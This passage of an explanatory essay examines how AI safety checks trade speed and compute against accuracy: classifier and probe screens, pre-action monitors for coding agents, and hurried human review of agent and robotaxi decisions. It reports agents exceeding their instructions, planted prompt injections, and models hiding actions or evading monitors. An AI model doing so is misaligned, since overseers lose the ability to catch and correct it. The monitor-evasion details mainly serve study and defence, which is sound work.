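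Blocking the 367 cleared exchanges with high scores would raise the share of harmful exchanges caught from 85.5% to 92.5%. It would also block 297 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if missing a harmful exchange is more than about four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Alternatively, the system could send just these 367 to a slower but better reviewer. Passing on the score takes almost no time, but the score helps less if the screen and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

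### Screening conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for several generations of its checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check requests and replies separately, mainly to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

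Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads each reply together with the request, because a reply's meaning can depend on it. They then put a smaller classifier in front as a screen, and later replaced that smaller classifier with a probe. To test each system, people tried to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. A method counted as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of them.

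| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The small classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. It still accounted for about 77% of the pair's compute because it ran on all traffic, so replacing it with a probe saved a great deal of compute. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. If the older pair used as much compute as the 2025 system, the newest system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. It refuses one query in 2,000, and the rate of wrongful blocks is lower because some of those refusals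 are correct.

The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. The newest system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the older pair's failure rate, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 failures in that many attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and rewards also changed between systems, which makes their failure rates harder to compare.

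The newest system does not reduce the probe's result to a yes or no. For exchanges that reach the classifier, it calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and 3 to about 95%. Suppose the classifier gives two exchanges a score of −1, or 27%, while the probe gives the first a 3 and the second a 0.5. The first exchange's final score is then 1.2, or 77%, and the second's is about −0.18, or 46%. With a cutoff at 50%, the system blocks only the first, whereas the classifier alone would have let both through. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did, which helps to explain why combining them works well.

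Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses Kramár and colleagues' probe to check whether prompts to Gemini ask for help with cyberattacks. A very low score lets the prompt through, a very high one flags it, and only the uncertain cases go to a larger model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Flash costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probe.

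The table compares Flash with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected and with an older kind of probe that averages its score over the whole prompt.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
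| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The selected probe was about as good as Flash on short attacks and better on long ones, but it missed twice as many attacks that developed over several turns. Both probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations. Adding very long prompts to a probe's training data produced similar results but took 22 times as much computation, so a better design also saved computation before deployment.

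Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's cutoff by weighting the rate of wrongly flagged ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because attacks are rare, each missed attack still counts far more than each wrongful flag, about 1,000 times as much if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack.

Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's two-stage monitors, in which a fast classifier determines whether a conversation concerns a sensitive field such as biology, and a second check that uses more compute runs only if it does. The classifier also sends homework questions in these fields to the second check, which is acceptable because the classifier does not block anything itself.

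For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an answer partway through. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. That figure does not measure how many harmful cases the safeguards miss, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can obstruct harmless users. Those users can retry the request on a less capable model, which is a middle course between allowing and refusing it.

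### Checking actions before they happen

An agent's action can do damage as soon as it runs, so a check is most useful beforehand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's coding agent avoids running that check on every action. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, are on a fixed list and run without it. Edits inside the project also skip the check, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A classifier checks most other actions, including web requests and shell commands.

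Suppose an unwanted edit costs $10 to undo and happens once in 1,000 edits. A check that catches 83% of such edits saves, on average, less than a cent per edit. If a mistaken deletion from a live database costs $1 million and happens once in 100,000 database commands, the same check saves an average of $8.30 per command. If the check costs two cents each time, it is worth running on the database commands but not on the edits.

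Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is quick: it outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning in writing. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions, 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
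|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks. It confirmed about 89% of the real unauthorized actions it received, close to the 90% in the earlier example. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The reasoning stage receives the same material as the quick stage, with a different final instruction, so it has no record of how suspicious the action seemed earlier. Passing on a suspicion score might help, but it would not fix the main weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

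After a wrongful block, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. An agent stuck on one unusual task may trigger the same mistake several times, so wrongful blocks may not be independent. If they were, three in a row would be extremely rare at a rate of 0.4%.

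Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands researchers planted in a study. In separate tests with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The check adds a small number of tokens to each action.

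OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reviews the agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

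If each review took three seconds, the 720 reviews would add 36 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for reviewing everything. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI tracks the added delay but do not give a figure. In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of simulated cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions and 99.3% of simulated prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a file or web page to take control of an agent. It denied 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. Some of those denials may have been correct, so this figure is not an exact measure of wrongful blocks.

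A check is easier to judge when testers also run the agent without it. Trajectory Labs did this in a study of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attacks on Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time with auto mode off and never with it on, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

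A reviewer may also fail to answer in time. If actions went ahead after a timeout, the protection would disappear when the servers were busiest. But treating every timeout as a denial would wrongly suggest to the agent that the action was dangerous. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove an action unsafe.

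In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". The monitors examine the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the monitors will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may then be able to review the action and continue. If another company's software calls the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. An uncertain judgment by the monitors can therefore have different consequences depending on whether the interface lets a user review it.

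### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A car has to act before it reaches an obstacle, but a chatbot can usually delay a sentence for a second without harm, and an agent can often wait or undo what it has done. Time pressure is therefore a weaker reason to use a crude check on a language model than in a car. The cost of computation across all users is a stronger reason, but two-stage systems have reduced that cost considerably.

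Some people deliberately seek dangerous help from language models and can keep looking for weaknesses in the checks, unlike a pedestrian near a self-driving car. If each attempt had an independent 14.5% chance of getting past the pair of checks in the earlier example, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Closing the account after the first confirmed attempt would reduce the chance to 14.5% per account. Slow reviews can therefore make fast checks more effective, even though they come too late to stop the original answer.

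People learn from failed attempts to get past a check, so their attempts are not independent. Error rates on a fixed set of test cases can therefore make a check look safer than it is. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 42% of the attack prompts that another AI model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues' tests are more informative about such attackers, because people spent an estimated 1,700 hours trying to defeat the newest system.

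Besides deadlines, false alarms and message formats, the possibility of manipulation gives designers a reason to discard information. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the record before the classifier reads it, so that persuasive excuses and planted instructions can't influence the decision. In tests on agents that exceeded their instructions, the classifier performed worse when this material was included.

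This choice has a drawback if a model conceals what it is doing. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested monitors on tasks in which the model could secretly do something unwanted. Monitors that read only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were much less reliable than those that also read its reasoning. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary because each can catch cases the other misses.

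Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. Giving a monitor more time to read will not help it find evidence that is missing from the text.

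## Human review with too little time

A system that is unsure can also ask a person. The Tempe operator and the BlueCruise drivers had to notice a hazard on their own, but a remote assistant or a user approving an agent's command receives an explicit question. Asking works only if the person has enough time and information to answer well and the system doesn't treat the answer as more certain than it is.

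### A question about a school bus

Driverless taxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who answer queries from the cars but usually do not steer them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The taxi sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

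The taxi's prompt combined two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could be an answer to either question, or perhaps mean that the agent could not see the signals clearly. It also did not show how sure the agent was.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software was 80% sure the signals were active and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an agent's "No" lowers the probability of active signals to 7.5%. If waiting a little longer has a loss of 1 and passing a bus with active signals has an expected loss of 1,000, the car should wait whenever that probability is above 0.1%. Even if agents were wrong only once in 1,000 answers, the probability would be 0.4%, and the car should still wait. A car that treats the answer as certain sets the probability to zero and drives on.

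The NTSB has not published the software's own estimate or explained how the taxi used the reply. Waymo writes in *Advice, not control* that its cars can use or reject an agent's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned gave similar assurances. The report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on them.

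The taxi had already stopped, so it had no deadline and could have asked a second agent or waited for the bus to leave. Asking two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would also have preserved more of the uncertainty and taken the agent only slightly longer.

### Delays and staffing

Markey's office also asked the companies how long information takes to travel between a car and an agent. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 ms for agents in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. Nuro reported 200 ms. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 ms, but up to 500 ms in the worst case. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 ms. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

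The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance, where the agent answers a question and the car drives itself. A round trip at Waymo's overseas delay takes half a second. A car at 35 mph travels about 8 m in that time, but the delay matters much less when the car is stationary.

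Delay probably does not explain the wrong answer in Austin. The agent was in Michigan, so the typical one-way delay would have been 150 ms. Four vehicles passed the bus between the taxi's stop and the agent's reply, so the signals had probably been on for several seconds and should have been visible in a picture 150 ms old. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and its preliminary facts do not include any mention of delay or how long the agent looked before replying.

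Staffing can limit the time available for each review. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. But if a power cut darkened the traffic lights and 500 cars sent requests at once, the last ones would wait about three and a half minutes, and the agents would have a strong incentive to hurry.

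Outsiders can't tell how close the companies come to this limit, because all seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars send requests for help. According to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, Waymo said its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone responds. The requests that people answer are therefore likely to be the harder ones.

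### The recall query

The Austin incident happened after Waymo had tried to fix its cars' behavior around school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then pass it while the signals were still on. Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated all affected cars by November 17, 2025. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

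On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix, though NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query does not establish that the fix failed, and the public accounts do not show how many of the incidents involved a remote agent.

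Koopman had already counted two failed fixes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He notes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and Waymo refused. A pause would have avoided the doubtful judgments by both the software and the agents.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Users of AI agents answer similar questions much more often, because many agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a message. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

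A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

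A better test is to plant dangerous commands and count how many reviewers block, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to something that keeps recurring. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it offers automated approval as the alternative.

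Independent experiments found better but still poor results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who reviewed each action individually spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, about 8 seconds per action. They approved 40% of the unrequested actions.

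Another group first wrote standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules were meant to settle decisions in advance, but participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, participants approved 67% of them. Overall, this group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group without rules and did not reliably save time.

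Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what the prompt should show. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows. The recipient and file name look harmless, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

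| What the prompt showed | Median time (s) | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 33.2 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People with more evidence took about twice as long and approved far fewer unsafe requests. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. If it is real, better organization can both improve decisions and save time. Participants could take as long as they liked, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have used the fuller evidence in 16 seconds. Half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, but such requests are rare in ordinary use, so people have less reason to stay alert.

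### Signs of habituation at work

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

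Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they didn't measure the code's quality directly. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of longer queues than closer reading.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42% said they sometimes skimmed or skipped an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the generated code and only tested whether it worked. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so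 that people can focus on those that can't.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

Users who approve actions automatically can still oversee the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, though an interruption can come too late if the action is irreversible.

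### How many reviewers it takes

The number of people needed to review an agent's actions is

reviewers = actions per second × seconds per review / share of working time spent reviewing

Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each take four actions a minute, or 120,000 actions an hour, and that reviewers are busy 70% of the time. The table compares reviewing every action with reviewing 7.2% of them, the share that left the sandbox in OpenAI's illustrative sample of Codex actions. The review times are roughly those in Yan's experiment and in Hossain and colleagues' tests of a short description and a summary.

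| Time per review | Reviewers for every action | Reviewers for 7.2% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 380 | 27 |
| 16 s | 760 | 55 |
| 33 s | 1,570 | 113 |

Few companies would hire 1,570 people to watch 500 agents. If the staff is fixed, each review has to be shorter. A developer who supervises five such agents alone has three seconds for each action, less than half the time Yan's participants took.

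Even a modest number of decisions takes up a lot of the day. Anthropic writes that it prompts developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions daily. 200 decisions would take 110 minutes at 33 seconds each and about 27 minutes at 8 seconds each.

The work is also monotonous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each review takes 8 seconds, a reviewer sees a dangerous action about once every 2.2 hours. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's study, the reviewer would catch one about every 16 hours. Sending reviewers fewer, more doubtful actions makes the job feasible and gives them more reason to pay attention.

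### Automation bias under time pressure

Reviewers often receive a recommendation along with the question. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when doing so took extra effort.

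Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated. After ten correct suggestions meant to build trust, it gave wrong ones in 12 of 40 cases, so the drop may be a different size in hospitals.

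Evidence on time pressure is more mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. AI help improved the experts' accuracy overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger, and the experts gave more weight to the AI's estimate when time was short.

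In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of face photos for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether the two photos showed the same person, then could change their answer after seeing the answer from a system that was right 92.3% of the time. The system's help improved accuracy most at 2 seconds. When the system was wrong, it reduced people's accuracy at all three time limits. Each person saw only two wrong answers from the system per time limit, so the experiment is a weak test of whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong answers.

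When time is short, reviewers can reasonably rely more on a system that is more accurate than a hurried person. But if the system refers only its doubtful cases, reviewers see the cases where its suggestions are least reliable. A reviewer who copies the suggestion adds no information, so software that treats the approval as independent evidence will raise its confidence estimate without justification.

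### Review times in military targeting

The most serious allegations of hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

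Such a check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. If 100 of 1,000 marked people were not militants, and nearly all of those 100 were men, the check would miss nearly all of the errors. Spending longer on each check would help only if the officers also examined the evidence linking each person to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets legal and military criteria. The 20-second figure comes from the officers' accounts, not from logs of individual reviews.

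### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but Article 14 requires providers to design other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

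Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions per person. A reviewer with three seconds per case may be able to override the system but have little chance to work out when to do so. Whether this counts as effective oversight would depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effective".

The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

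### Testing before a model's release

People who test a new model before its release also work against a deadline. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some of its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. That same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software.

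OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten some tests. For example, if one computer needs 100 hours to run a set of 10,000 fixed questions, 100 computers can run it in one hour. But a person searching for a new way to misuse a model learns from each failed attempt, so adding testers does not fully make up for a shorter test. If one skilled person needs three weeks to find a weakness, a one-week test will probably miss it.

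A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum testing time, so a developer can comply after a week of tests.
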